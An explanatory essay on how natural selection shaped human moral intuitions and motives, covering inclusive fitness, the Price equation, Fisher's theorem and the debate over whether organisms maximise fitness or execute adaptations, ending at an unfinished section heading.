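# The evolutionary origin of moral intuitions, and the gap between what natural selection favours and what humans value

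## Natural selection, fitness and moral intuition

Moral intuitions are judgements and feelings about right and wrong that people have without conscious reasoning, such as the judgement that a cheat deserves punishment or that parents owe more to their own children than to a stranger's. Biologists and psychologists study how humans came to have these intuitions, and philosophers ask whether the answer should change anyone's confidence in them. Both groups start from natural selection, the process by which heritable traits become more common when they lead their bearers to leave more offspring. Both also have to account for the fact that the people this process produced want food, love, fairness and friendship mostly for their own sake, and seldom think about how many copies of their genes they will leave behind.

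Adoption illustrates the gap between what natural selection favours and what people value. A couple adopts an unrelated baby, comes to love the child and wants it to flourish for its own sake. On the standard biological account, humans are capable of such love because, over many generations, parents who cared for their young left more surviving descendants than parents who did not, and those descendants inherited the tendency to care. The couple know that their adopted child inherited nothing from them, but they do not see this as a reason to love the child less.

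Attachment in adoptive families seems to be much the same as in other families. *Brain plasticity in pregnancy and the postpartum period* reports that in foster mothers, as in biological mothers, levels of the hormone oxytocin are associated with caregiving and with the brain's response to cues of the child. However, parents do not always treat adopted and biological children equally. Gibby, Wikle and Thomas (2021), in *Adoption Status and Parental Investments*, compared siblings within American families that had both, and found that parents spent less time each day with the adopted children. For 90% of the children, parents sent either all the siblings to private school or none, but where parents did distinguish, the adopted child was less likely to go. Earlier studies had mostly compared adoptive families with other families, and had found that adoptive parents invest as much or more. Gibby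 and colleagues raise the possibility that people who adopt are an unusual group to begin with. *Grandparental Childcare for Biological, Adopted, and Step-Offspring* found that grandparents helped with childcare as much where the tie was adoptive as where it was biological, and less where it was a step-relationship. Relatedness may therefore affect how some parents divide their time, but people can clearly love a child they are not related to.

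### Natural selection

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's theory down to three conditions. In slightly simplified form they are:

- variation: the individuals in a population differ from one another in body and behaviour;
- heredity: offspring tend to take after their parents in these respects;
- differential reproduction: individuals with some traits survive and reproduce at higher rates than individuals with others.

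The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells Darwin's example of wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and are less likely to starve before they breed, and their pups tend to have long legs too. Over generations, long legs spread through the population. This spread depends on heredity. If long legs came only from accidents of a pup's own growth, the pups of long-legged wolves would be no more likely than other pups to have them.

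None of this requires a mind, or even an organism. Lewontin described experiments in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues used an enzyme to copy molecules of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, in a simple laboratory mixture. Copying errors produced variants. When the mixture contained a substance that hinders copying, the ordinary molecules took 4.1 minutes to double in number, while one resistant variant took 2.0. At those rates, a mixture that began with equal numbers of each would be about four-fifths resistant after eight minutes. Biologists would say that selection "favoured" the resistant variant, a figure of speech meaning only that it multiplied faster than its rival because of its properties.

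Natural selection occurs only when a difference in traits causes a difference in reproduction. A population can also change by luck, which biologists call drift. If a landslide happens to bury most of the short-legged wolves in a valley, long-legged wolves will make up a larger share of the survivors, even though their legs had nothing to do with it. Another landslide could as easily have buried mostly long-legged wolves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, knowing that variants reproduce at different rates is not enough to tell whether selection or drift is at work.

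### Fitness and inclusive fitness

Fitness is expected reproductive success, which is roughly how many offspring an organism with given traits would leave on average in a given environment. A strong, fast wolf that dies young in a landslide was still fit, even though it left no pups.

Natural selection depends only on fitness relative to rivals. In Spiegelman's experiments, both kinds of RNA doubled every minute once the substance hindering their replication was absent. Both multiplied faster than before, but neither gained on the other.

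However, counting only an individual's own offspring ignores the copies of its genes that other relatives carry. *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (Hamilton, 1964) begins with parental care. An animal that spends food and effort on the young it already has may end up with more adult offspring than one that saves its energy for later breeding. A gene that causes such care can then spread, since each of the young has a one-half chance of carrying it. A full brother or sister has the same chance. Hamilton saw little difference between offspring and other relatives, as far as the gene's spread is concerned, except how closely related they are. A gene for helping siblings, or even cousins, could therefore spread in the same way.

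He called the measure that takes account of this inclusive fitness. Begin with the offspring that an individual raises to adulthood. Subtract whatever part of that result it owes to help from others, and add back whatever harm from others cost it. Then add the effects that the individual itself has on the reproduction of its relatives, each weighted by relatedness: one-half for a full sibling, one-quarter for a half-sibling, one-eighth for a cousin, and zero for anyone whose relationship is negligible. (Strictly, according to *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, the subtraction covers only social effects peculiar to the individual's own surroundings. Effects that reach everyone in the population alike stay in.)

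If a woman raises two children unaided, and her help allows her sister to raise two more than she otherwise would, the woman's inclusive fitness is two plus half of two, or three. Her sister's inclusive fitness excludes the two extra children because they are already counted in the woman's.

The adopted baby adds nothing to this account, because any benefit it gets from the couple's care has a weight of zero. If they had taken in an orphaned niece instead, the weight would have been one-quarter.

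### Adaptations and by-products

An adaptation is a trait that exists because it raised its bearers' fitness in past environments, so it may do its bearers no good today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* gives the example of the human taste for fatty food, which evolved because it was beneficial but no longer is in an economy full of fast food. A by-product is a trait that selection did not favour in its own right but that accompanies a trait it did favour. For example, carrying oxygen raised fitness, and blood is red because haemoglobin, the molecule in it that carries oxygen, happens to be red.

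Love for an unrelated adopted child may well be a by-product in this sense. The adaptation would be the tendency to care for one's own young, which would extend to other young when they are close enough. According to *Non-kin adoption in the common vampire bat*, adoption has been reported in 120 species of mammal, and misdirected parental care is one possible cause. It remains unclear whether adopting non-kin ever raises the adopter's fitness.

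The distinction also applies to morality. The capacity to make moral judgements may be an adaptation, perhaps because it helped ancestral groups to cooperate, or it may be a by-product of general intelligence in a reflective animal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither answer settles where any particular judgement comes from. People could have an evolved capacity for moral judgement and still work out their moral views for themselves, as they do their views in physics. Or the capacity could be a by-product, while evolved emotions such as resentment strongly influenced the judgements people made.

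### Proximate and ultimate explanation

One explanation for why parents love their children is hormones and months of close contact. Another is that caring parents left more descendants. Both can be true. The biologist Ernst Mayr gave the classic statement of the distinction between these two kinds of explanation, using a much smaller example.

Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August. He gave four answers, which he thought equally legitimate. A mass of cold air had passed over that day. The shortening days had already made the bird ready to migrate. Its species had evolved a genetic make-up that responds to such signals, while the screech owl nesting next to it lacked this make-up and stayed put. A warbler lives on insects, so it would starve in a New Hampshire winter.

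The cold air and short days are part of the proximate explanation, which describes the mechanism that produced the behaviour in this bird on this night. The lack of winter food and the inherited make-up are part of the ultimate explanation, which describes the selective history behind that mechanism. Mayr held that a full understanding needs both, and that many heated arguments in biology had come from people answering different questions. He gave the example of the tadpole, whose growth of legs older writers had explained as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb objected that feeding thyroid gland to even the youngest tadpole makes it grow legs, at an age when it could not live on land. Loeb's point concerns the mechanism, so it does not refute the older explanation.

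Warblers evolved a mechanism for migrating because birds that stayed for the winter would have starved. The mechanism responds to daylight and temperature, so the bird does not need to foresee the winter. Mayr was willing to call the bird's behaviour purposive in the modest sense that a programmed computer's behaviour is, but he denied that natural selection has any purpose.

Parental love fits the same pattern. Hamilton's argument about genes in offspring provides the ultimate explanation. The proximate explanation involves hormones, and contact with the infant can be enough to start parental care. *Brain plasticity in pregnancy and the postpartum period* notes that even virgin female rats begin to mother pups after spending enough time with them.

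### Moral intuitions and considered judgements

Love can motivate an action without any moral judgement. A mother may feed her baby simply because she loves it. She makes a moral judgement when she thinks that parents *ought* to feed their babies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly treats sympathy and altruism as relevant to morality in so far as they bear on judgements about how one ought to behave, and as at most "proto-morality" without such judgements.

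Suppose the mother hears that a neighbour leaves his baby hungry, and is appalled. Her reaction is a moral intuition, a judgement or feeling that something is wrong that arrives without conscious reasoning. She might have trouble saying what it is based on if pressed. A considered moral judgement, by contrast, is one that a person holds after looking for reasons and comparing the case with others, and that she is prepared to change if the reasons turn out to be bad.

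A moral intuition and a reasoned moral judgement can have the same content. The victim of a swindle feels at once that the swindler did wrong and deserves punishment, and a magistrate may come to the same conclusion after a day of evidence and argument. They reached it in different ways, which affects how we would explain their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares reasoned moral judgement with mathematics. If someone believes that there is a prime number between 5,000 and 10,000, we would normally explain this by saying she has seen a proof that a prime lies between any whole number above one and its double, rather than look to her evolutionary past. An intuition has no conscious reasoning behind it, so the obvious places to look for an explanation are upbringing, culture and natural selection. In practice, intuition and reasoning are hard to separate, since reflection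 usually starts from intuitions and people sometimes make up reasons for verdicts they have already reached.

### The gap and the indifference claim

Two claims connect natural selection with what people value, and it is easy to confuse them.

Selection produces motives whose content, meaning what they are desires for, is not fitness. Adoptive parents, for example, desire their child's welfare. The spread of gene copies helps explain why humans have such desires, but it is not what the parents want. This difference between what selection favours and what the evolved creature wants is the gap. Such a creature is an "adaptation-executor", which runs mechanisms that once raised fitness without having fitness as its goal. The same is true of simpler animals. Mayr describes how a newly hatched goose accepts as its parent the first moving object it can follow. In the wild that object would normally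 be its mother, which is enough to explain why selection favoured the habit, even though the gosling has no interest in its own descendants.

The other claim, the indifference claim, is that whether a moral judgement is correct plays no role in whether selection favours it. On this view, the intuition that parents should care for their children spread because people who had it left more descendants, and it would have spread just as well if it were mistaken. The claim does not imply that the intuition is mistaken, or that moral realism, the view that some moral truths hold independently of anyone's attitudes, is true or false.

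Either claim could be true without the other. Imagine a people who want friendship and justice for their own sake and never think about their descendants. Seeing correctly what is fair helps them reproduce because it is correct, much as seeing correctly where a cliff ends does. There is a gap between what selection favours and what these people value, since they don't want fitness, but the indifference claim is false of them.

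The indifference claim would hold even for people whose only basic desire was to leave as many copies of their genes as possible. There would be no gap between what they valued and what selection favours. But the moral judgements that spread among them would still be the ones that helped them copy their genes, whether or not those judgements were correct.

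## What natural selection maximises

Biologists often write that natural selection maximises fitness. Textbooks of behavioural ecology, which explains animal behaviour by its effects on survival and reproduction, use this as a working assumption. Many population geneticists, who study how gene frequencies change, think it is false as a general claim. Whether it is true affects how we should describe the gap between what selection favours and what people value. If selection did maximise fitness, it would be tempting to call fitness its goal and to see love and friendship as departures from it.

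### The Price equation

Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, introduced a general mathematical treatment of selection. Its central equation is now known by his name:

mean fitness × change in the trait's average = covariance of fitness and trait + transmission term

In symbols, w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz), where w is the number of offspring an individual leaves, z is its value for some trait, such as leg length, and a bar marks an average over the population. The covariance is the average of the product wz minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The transmission term, E(w Δz), covers any tendency of offspring to differ from their parents. It is the average, over all parents, of each parent's number of offspring times the average difference between those offspring and the parent.

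Suppose half of a population carries a trait (z = 1) and each carrier leaves two offspring (w = 2), while the rest (z = 0) leave one each (w = 1). Every offspring has a single parent and the same z as that parent, so the transmission term is zero. Mean fitness is 1.5. The average of wz is 1, since wz is 2 for half the population and 0 for the other half. The covariance is therefore 1 − (1.5 × 0.5), or 0.25. Dividing by mean fitness gives a change of 1/6, so the trait goes from 1/2 of the population to 2/3. Counting offspring gives the same result. If 100 carriers leave 200 offspring and 100 non-carriers leave 100, then 200 of the 300 offspring, or 2/3, carry the trait.

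If a quarter of the carriers' offspring fail to inherit the trait, the transmission term becomes −0.25, which cancels the covariance. The trait's frequency then stays at one-half, even though carriers still leave twice as many offspring as non-carriers.

The Price equation holds whatever the reason for the covariance between a trait and fitness, so it covers drift as well as selection. In *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, Okasha and Otsuka describe it as a statistical identity and argue that its terms represent causes such as selection only with added assumptions about what causes what. The equation also does not require mean fitness to rise.

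### How selection can lower average fitness

Imagine animals that meet in random pairs. Each would leave one offspring if nobody helped anybody. Helping costs the helper one offspring and gives its partner three more. The number of offspring an animal leaves then depends on what both of them do:

| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Animal helps | 3 | 0 |
| Animal does not help | 4 | 1 |

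An animal leaves one more offspring by not helping, whatever its partner does. If a share p of the population are helpers, helpers leave 3p offspring on average and non-helpers leave 1 + 3p. Non-helpers therefore spread if offspring tend to behave like their parents. The population average is 1 + 2p, which is 3 when everyone helps and 1 when nobody does.

If one animal in a hundred is a non-helper at the start, helpers are a minority after 15 generations and fewer than one in a hundred after 19. Average fitness falls throughout. This result depends on the animals being paired at random, so that helpers are no more likely than others to receive help. Helping can spread if helpers mostly meet other helpers, as may happen among relatives, and Hamilton's rule gives the condition for this.

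Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, takes a similar case from a textbook by Futuyma and Kirkpatrick. Some bushes in a population evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die. While trees are rare, the extra water and nutrients they gain more than make up for the resources that go into a trunk. Once every plant is a tree, they all put resources into trunks and shade one another, and they produce less fruit than the bushes did.

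The same process can drive a species towards extinction. Suppose a new disease halves the number of offspring that each animal in the helping model leaves. Helpers and non-helpers lose the same proportion, so non-helpers spread as fast as before. But average fitness is now 1/2 + p, so the population grows while more than half of the animals are helpers and shrinks after that. Once almost no helpers are left, it roughly halves every generation, even though non-helpers have had the advantage throughout. A real population might be saved because the survivors have more food each as numbers fall, but that would not be an effect of selection.

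In *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, Schulz (2014) distinguishes the claim that selection favours the fittest of the traits available at a given time from the claim that it maximises the average fitness of the population. The second claim is true only in special cases. In the helping model, selection favours the fittest available trait in every generation but never maximises average fitness. Even the first claim is quite limited, because selection works by small improvements on existing traits and may never reach a better trait if getting there requires passing through worse ones.

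Average fitness can also fall when animals do not affect one another. In sexual species, offspring receive a new mixture of their parents' genes, and a gene that benefited a parent may be harmful in combination with the offspring's other genes. Birch (2016), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, cites a 1964 model by Moran in which two genes interact, average fitness declines over time, and the population settles far from any maximum.

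### Fisher's fundamental theorem

All this seems to conflict with the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the geneticist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. The theorem equates the rate of increase in a population's fitness with its additive genetic variance in fitness, which is the part of the variation in fitness that one could predict by adding up the average effects of each individual's genes. A variance cannot be negative, so the theorem appears to imply that average fitness never falls.

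Fisher knew that average fitness could fall, and constructed an example himself. In 1972 Price suggested a reading of Fisher's fundamental theorem that is consistent with such falls. On this reading, the theorem describes only part of the change in average fitness, the part that would have occurred if every gene had kept its initial average effect on fitness. In Birch's version, for a population with separate generations, this partial change equals the additive genetic variance in fitness divided by average fitness.

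The helping model shows the difference. When half the animals are helpers, helpers leave 1.5 offspring on average and non-helpers 2.5, with a mean of 2. The additive variance is 1/4, and dividing it by the mean gives the theorem's rise of 1/8. In the next generation, the share of helpers falls to 3/8. If helpers and non-helpers still left 1.5 and 2.5 offspring, mean fitness would be 2.125, which is the rise of 1/8. But because there are fewer helpers to meet, every animal has on average 3/8 of an offspring less, so actual mean fitness falls to 1.75.

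Fisher's theorem correctly gives the rise of 1/8 but leaves out the loss of 3/8. In the companion article *Fitness maximization*, Birch compares selection to someone who pushes a population uphill with one hand and reshapes the hill with the other, though he warns that the metaphor may mislead.

The philosopher Samir Okasha has defended a version of the view that the partial change is what selection itself contributes, with the rest due to changes in the environment. He takes the partial change to be the effect of selection in a constant environment, where a gene's environment includes the other genes it occurs with. Birch replies that selection often cannot act in a constant environment of this kind, because selection itself changes that environment. This seems right for the helping model, where the loss of 3/8 happens only because selection has removed helpers. Average fitness does rise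 reliably under some conditions, for example where a single gene affects only survival, mating is random and each type's fitness does not depend on how common it is. Fisher's theorem does not extend that result to populations in general.

### Do organisms act as if they maximised inclusive fitness?

Behavioural ecologists usually treat individuals as the ones doing the maximising. They model an animal as if it chose, from the behaviours open to it, the one that gives it the highest inclusive fitness, without believing that it really makes such a choice. This assumption lets them predict, for example, how many eggs a bird should lay in a year, and they can test the prediction by counting the eggs.

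The collapse of helping is consistent with this assumption. Once nobody helps, an animal that began to help would lose an offspring and get nothing back. Each animal is doing the best it can given what the others do (a Nash equilibrium, in game theory), even though average fitness is as low as it can go.

Grafen (2002), in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program*, set out to give the assumption a mathematical foundation. He borrowed the idea of an optimisation programme, a set of options and a quantity to maximise, from economics. He proved links between such programmes and the Price equation. Roughly, if every individual has the best available trait, then individuals do not differ in expected fitness, and no available trait would spread if it appeared. The converse also holds. In 2006 Grafen extended the proofs to social behaviour, with inclusive fitness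 as the quantity to maximise.

Birch accepts the proofs but doubts that they show organisms evolving towards maximum fitness. His example is sickle-cell anaemia. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene resist malaria, people with two copies suffer from anaemia, and people with none lack the resistance. If everyone in a malarial region had exactly one copy, everyone would have the best available trait, and by Grafen's criterion there would be no scope for selection. But if they mated at random, only half of their children would have one copy, while a quarter would have two and a quarter none, so the population would leave its optimum within one generation. When the gene's frequency does settle, the population always includes some people with anaemia and some without resistance.

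Peter Hammerstein, a theoretical biologist, responds to such cases by comparing an evolving population to a streetcar that makes temporary stops on the way to its final one. The sickle-cell mixture would be a temporary stop, because a mutation might one day give resistance to malaria without the risk of anaemia. Birch agrees that this can happen. But it depends on whether a suitable mutation arises and whether malaria lasts long enough for it to spread, and theory alone cannot predict either.

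Some populations may never settle into a stable state. Sotala describes bacteria that make both a toxin and its antidote. They kill off their competitors until every survivor is immune. Making the toxin then wastes energy, so bacteria that make only the antidote take over. With the toxin gone, the antidote is also a waste, and bacteria lose it. Bacteria that make both can then invade again. At each step the fitter variant spreads, but the steps don't add up to an overall improvement.

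Grafen's proofs also assume that a trait's fitness does not depend on how common the trait is. One proposed remedy treats the make-up of the population as part of the environment that everyone faces, so the best trait may change from one generation to the next. Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, finds it implausible that anything closely related to fitness is maximised in such cases.

Inclusive fitness can also be hard to calculate. If two hunters together catch more than twice what either would catch alone, it is unclear how much of the surplus to count towards each one's inclusive fitness. Okasha and Martens, among others, have shown that in such cases simple ways of adding up effects on relatives can wrongly predict which gene will spread. Several critics prefer to use an individual's expected number of offspring, which gives correct predictions in a wider range of models.

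*Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* (Levin and Grafen, 2019) concedes that selection is not guaranteed to maximise inclusive fitness in a fully general model. It still prefers inclusive fitness to offspring number as a guide to how organisms are built, because an animal's offspring number depends partly on the genes of its social partners, which it cannot adjust, whereas inclusive fitness counts the effects of its own behaviour. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* (Levin and Grafen, 2021) narrows the technical objection, arguing that earlier models had not used Hamilton's definition and that inclusive fitness is maximised in those models if individuals can mix behaviours in different proportions.

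Others accept that organisms appear to maximise something but disagree about what it is. Fromhage and Jennions propose "folk inclusive fitness", which adds to inclusive fitness the costs and benefits that an individual receives from its social partners. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* objects that this counts some offspring twice, crediting them to both the animal that gave help and the one that received it. Although the paper defends inclusive fitness, it describes as-if maximisation as a useful approximation.

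The two sides are now fairly close. Levin and Grafen adopt Birch's suggestion that inclusive fitness is an organising framework for studying social behaviour. Birch thinks that assuming optimal behaviour is a reasonable way to generate hypotheses, and that it has produced many good ones. He denies only that population genetics guarantees the assumption will hold. Many organisms do behave roughly as if they were maximising inclusive fitness, but where they do, this is a result of their particular history and needs its own explanation.

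### Sotala's objection

Sotala thinks it is misleading to say that evolution "optimised humans for" inclusive fitness. In his view, selection favours particular traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them. He was replying to the argument that an AI trained for one goal may end up pursuing another, just as evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness and humans ended up pursuing other things.

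His main example is a moth breeder who likes light colours. The breeder starts with 100 moths, in which the light variant of a gene makes up 60% of the copies and the dark variant 40%. The breeder lets all of the light moths breed, along with three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. In the next generation the light variant makes up 67.5%. If each breeding moth contributes a hundred eggs or sperm, the light variant has a fitness of 45 and the dark variant 32.5. The breeder was selecting for lightness, and the fitnesses measure how strongly, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was optimising for fitness.

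Dark peppered moths spread in English cities when soot blackened the surfaces they rested on, because this made them harder for birds to see. Light moths came back when the air cleared. On Sotala's account, selection favoured light moths, then dark ones, then light ones again. Saying that it favoured "fitness" throughout makes it sound as though the target was constant.

A commenter on the post accepted most of the biology but not the conclusion, arguing that the colours selection favours are not arbitrary. Dark moths spread in sooty places because they survived and reproduced better there, and light moths spread elsewhere for the same reason. A breeder's preference for light moths causes them to reproduce more, whereas in the wild there is no such preference, and the surroundings determine which colour reproduces better. The commenter concluded that survival and reproduction come closer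 to being what selection optimises than any particular colour does.

The commenter is right that fitness explains something a list of favoured colours would leave out. Someone who knows how visible each moth is to birds can predict which will spread in a wood nobody has studied. But this makes fitness a general description of which traits spread, not a target like the breeder's goal of lightness, because the breeder has a preference she could act on in some other way if breeding failed. The philosophical paper *Concepts of fitness and selection* reaches a view much like Sotala's. It examines four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that under each, fitness measures the intensity of selection, so one can state the basic theory of evolution without the word "fitness".

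In the discussion under his post, Sotala accepted a weaker version of the argument he was attacking, that a drive which once raised fitness will keep operating in new conditions, where it may affect fitness very differently. He rejected the stronger version, that humans now do something completely divorced from what selection favoured in them. The weaker version is about mechanisms and their effects, so it does not assume that selection had a target.

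### Stating the gap without a goal

*Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* distinguishes two uses of the word "fitness". In one, it describes how traits spread when they help their bearers to reproduce. In the other, it names an ultimate objective that is supposed to explain why the parts of an organism work together. A statement of the gap needs only the first:

- In past environments, some heritable mechanisms led their bearers to leave more copies of their genes than rivals did, and this is why those mechanisms became common.
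- Some of these mechanisms give people desires, and most of what people desire is something other than copies of their genes.

Both statements could be true even if selection lowered average fitness at every step. The non-helpers in the model could be animals that strongly dislike sharing. The dislike spreads because animals with it leave one more offspring than those without it, even though it makes the population worse off. The animals want to keep their food, but this desire became common because it led to more offspring. This explanation doesn't require selection to have a goal.

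The as-if dispute does not affect the gap either. If Grafen is right, organisms will tend to behave as though they were maximising inclusive fitness, at least in the conditions in which they evolved. This would apply to plants as well as people, so we cannot infer from it what anyone wants. If Birch is right, organisms may fall some way short of maximising inclusive fitness even in those conditions, but people would still have the same desires.

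Evolution does not want anything, so it is misleading to say that it wants people to have children while people want something else. Evidence can still show how far human behaviour falls short of a standard such as the number of surviving descendants, but the person asking the question chooses that standard.

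## What a motive is about and why it evolved

Around 1990, researchers who studied human behaviour in evolutionary terms disagreed about what to measure. Many tried to show that what people do today brings them more descendants than the alternatives would. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, objected that this had little to do with Darwin's theory, since a trait counts as an adaptation because of what it did for earlier generations. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, agreed. They argued that if a behaviour still leads to more descendants, and not just by luck, it does so because present conditions happen to resemble past ones in the ways that matter to an older mechanism.

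Tooby and Cosmides wrote, in a sentence quoted by LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness ..." A fitness-maximiser would work out, in each situation, which option would leave the most copies of its genes, and take it. An adaptation-executor follows rules that worked for its ancestors. Tooby and Cosmides give the rough example of eating when blood sugar is low and food is not too hard to get. As long as conditions stay the same, the two may behave almost identically.

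Tooby and Cosmides also had an explanation for why people confuse them. People often explain one another's behaviour by goals, and some parts of the mind do pursue goals, in that they drive behaviour until the world matches a state the mind represents. Natural selection looks a little like the pursuit of a goal because it also involves feedback, so people can easily suppose that the "goal" of evolution must also be the goal of the organisms that evolved.

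### The taste for sugar

Humans have a taste for sugar because calories were scarce for much of human evolution and sweetness was a good sign of them. People who enjoyed ripe fruit ate more of it and, on average, left more descendants than people who didn't. But the desire itself is for something sweet. Receptors on the tongue respond to sugar, the brain makes the experience pleasant, and the person wants more. This mechanism can work without representing descendants or checking whether calories are still scarce.

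The taste for sugar, like the taste for fatty food, therefore persists in places where cheap sugar makes people ill. The LessWrong Wiki points out that if taste buds adjusted to maximise fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

Artificial sweeteners separate sweetness from calories. Many people drink diet cola knowing it has almost no calories, and they enjoy it because it is sweet. Someone who wanted sweet things only for their calories would lose interest in diet cola once they knew it had almost none.

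Evolved mechanisms generally respond to signs of what mattered for fitness. Symons gives the example of men's sexual attraction to young women. Selection could only have produced a mechanism that responds to features of a woman's appearance that went with age in ancestral conditions, not one that detects age itself. If those features later change because women have fewer children or have them later, the mechanism still responds to appearance.

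### Testing what a motive is for

Some desires depend on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes someone who wants an espresso, believes the best place to get one is the espresso bar on Main Street, and so wants to go there. Her desire to go to the bar is instrumental, because she has it only as a means to the coffee. If she hears that the bar's machine has broken, she will no longer want to go, but she will still want an espresso. An ultimate desire is one a person does not have as a means to anything else.

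This suggests a way to test whether a creature wants something for the sake of fitness. We can look at a situation in which getting the thing doesn't help the creature's fitness, or harms it, and see whether the creature still pursues it. The creature has to know that the thing won't help, since someone who hasn't heard that the machine is broken will still set off for Main Street. If it knows and pursues the thing anyway, it didn't want the thing merely as a means to fitness.

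Symons describes a case of such a separation among the Efe, hunter-gatherers in the Ituri Forest of central Africa. Tobacco and cannabis had reached them only recently, and about half of the men and a third of the women smoked. Robert Bailey, who studied them, knew Efe who walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back the same day for a supply that lasted twelve hours. Smoking badly damaged their health. Heavy smokers also passed up chances to earn food and goods, and men with fewer possessions were less likely to find wives. The smokers may not have known all the risks, but they knew how much effort they were spending. Symons thinks it pointless to look for a hidden reproductive benefit, because there is no reason to expect one from drugs that act on brain mechanisms that evolved without them.

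Couples use contraception because they know it prevents conception, and they still want sex. This doesn't always conflict with fitness, since couples who space out their children may end up with more who survive. The conflict with fitness is clearer when a couple could easily raise another child and prefer not to. Tooby and Cosmides think that such cases rule out many hypotheses about the rules that govern human behaviour. They add that the Hutterites, a religious community in North America, average more than ten children per family, and that hardly anyone else shows an interest in copying them.

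Adoption separates a child's welfare from the spread of the parents' genes, and adoptive parents know this from the start. If they still want the child to flourish, they do not want this as a means to having descendants. The differences that Gibby and colleagues found between adopted and biological siblings suggest that some parents may also care about relatedness. People can have several motives, so we have to apply the test to each one separately.

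Suppose a man has brought up a girl for ten years when a genetic test shows that she is another man's daughter. If he had loved her only as a means to having descendants, he would now have no reason to love her. He might well be hurt, and angry with her mother, but if he still lies awake when the girl is ill, he wants her to be well for her own sake. Even if his love did fade, he may have wanted a daughter of his own rather than copies of his genes. If he had wanted gene copies, he should feel more than compensated if a clinic offered to make him the father of fifty children he would never meet.

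The same test applies to moral judgements. Suppose the mother who was appalled at her neighbour learns that his hungry baby will never be able to have children. Feeding the baby will not give his parents grandchildren, but she will presumably still think his father ought to feed him. Her judgement is about the baby and what his father owes him, whatever explains her tendency to make such judgements.

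People are often wrong about their own motives, and a person who wants to appear generous may be more convincing if he believes he is generous. This is a good reason not to rely on what people say they want. The test depends instead on what they do when they know the consequences, so it should also detect an unconscious desire for fitness if that desire is strong enough to govern behaviour. Such a desire should make men eager to donate sperm, for example. If someone claims that the desire stays hidden whenever people knowingly pass up a chance to have more descendants, then no behaviour could count against the claim, and the claim does not help to predict behaviour.

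Unconscious mechanisms can also serve fitness without anyone wanting to increase their fitness. In the first three months of pregnancy, when the embryo's organs are forming, many women come to find bitter or pungent foods disgusting. Symons reports Margie Profet's hypothesis that this pregnancy sickness protects the embryo from toxins in plants and bacteria. If Profet is right, the mechanism works by responding to smells and tastes, so a woman may feel sick at the smell of a dish that she knows to be harmless. We don't need to assume that she has an unconscious plan to protect the embryo.

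### Could an executor also be a maximiser?

A subtler objection is that executing adaptations and maximising fitness are compatible. A chess program searches for the moves that will give it the best position, and it does this by executing instructions. Organisms may likewise maximise fitness by executing adaptations. Fitness maximisation would then explain why they behave as they do, and the execution of adaptations would explain how.

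Two descriptions at different levels can both be true, as Mayr's explanations of the warbler's departure were. But we call the chess program a maximiser because of how it chooses moves internally. A typical program scores positions and looks for the move that leads to the highest score, even in a position that has never occurred before. If people scored their options in this way by how many copies of their genes would result, they would have treated the contraceptive pill as a threat.

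The chess program also shows how a maximiser can pursue something other than what it was built for. Suppose its score counts only pieces, and it reaches a position where giving up its queen would win the game, but only after more moves than it can look ahead. It will keep the queen. It maximises its score, which its programmers chose because a high score usually leads to a win. People might likewise turn out to maximise something, such as expected pleasure, but this would not make them maximisers of fitness.

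Couples who use condoms generally know that condoms prevent conception. Their behaviour therefore can't be explained by saying that organisms maximise *expected* fitness but form mistaken expectations in unfamiliar surroundings. Perhaps "expected" means only that people's mechanisms would have led to more descendants in the environments where they evolved. In that case, saying that people maximise expected fitness is just another way of saying that they execute adaptations.

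Human behavioural ecologists, who apply the as-if models of animal behaviour to people, can accept all of this. Sterelny explains in *From fitness to utility* that they model stable patterns of behaviour, not conscious thought. One of his examples is the spacing of births among the !Kung, foragers of southern Africa. When the group moves, a mother has to move with it, and she cannot care for a second child until the first can travel unassisted. The models treat the long interval between births as the best choice available under these conditions. !Kung women do not plan to maximise their surviving grandchildren, but they do plan to have healthy, well-fed children, and women who succeed in this tend to have higher fitness.

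These models also show that executors can change their behaviour when circumstances change. Salmon in risky rivers put everything into one breeding attempt and then die, and Sterelny doubts that they would hold anything back if the river became safe. People, by contrast, do adjust to their circumstances. Bliege Bird and colleagues have argued that Meriam men, on an island north of Australia, hunt turtles because success advertises their quality and earns them status. The hunters use shop-bought equipment, and the custom may be quite new, so nobody supposes that they inherited a drive to hunt turtles. They probably learned that their neighbours admire successful turtle hunters.

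Tooby and Cosmides accept that it can be useful to treat people as if they were maximising fitness, provided researchers remember that this is a metaphor. When such a model predicts behaviour correctly, they want to know which evolved mechanisms produce the match. Sterelny answers that people are good at tracking how their world works, and that what they want, such as healthy children or the respect of their neighbours, has tended to correlate with fitness. If so, the models should do worse where this correlation is weaker. Sterelny reports that they have been illuminating about small traditional societies but have had very little to say about large ones, except perhaps on the choice of mates. It is not obvious, for example, that people in modern Western societies who maximise their wealth also maximise their fitness.

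### Evolutionary and psychological altruism

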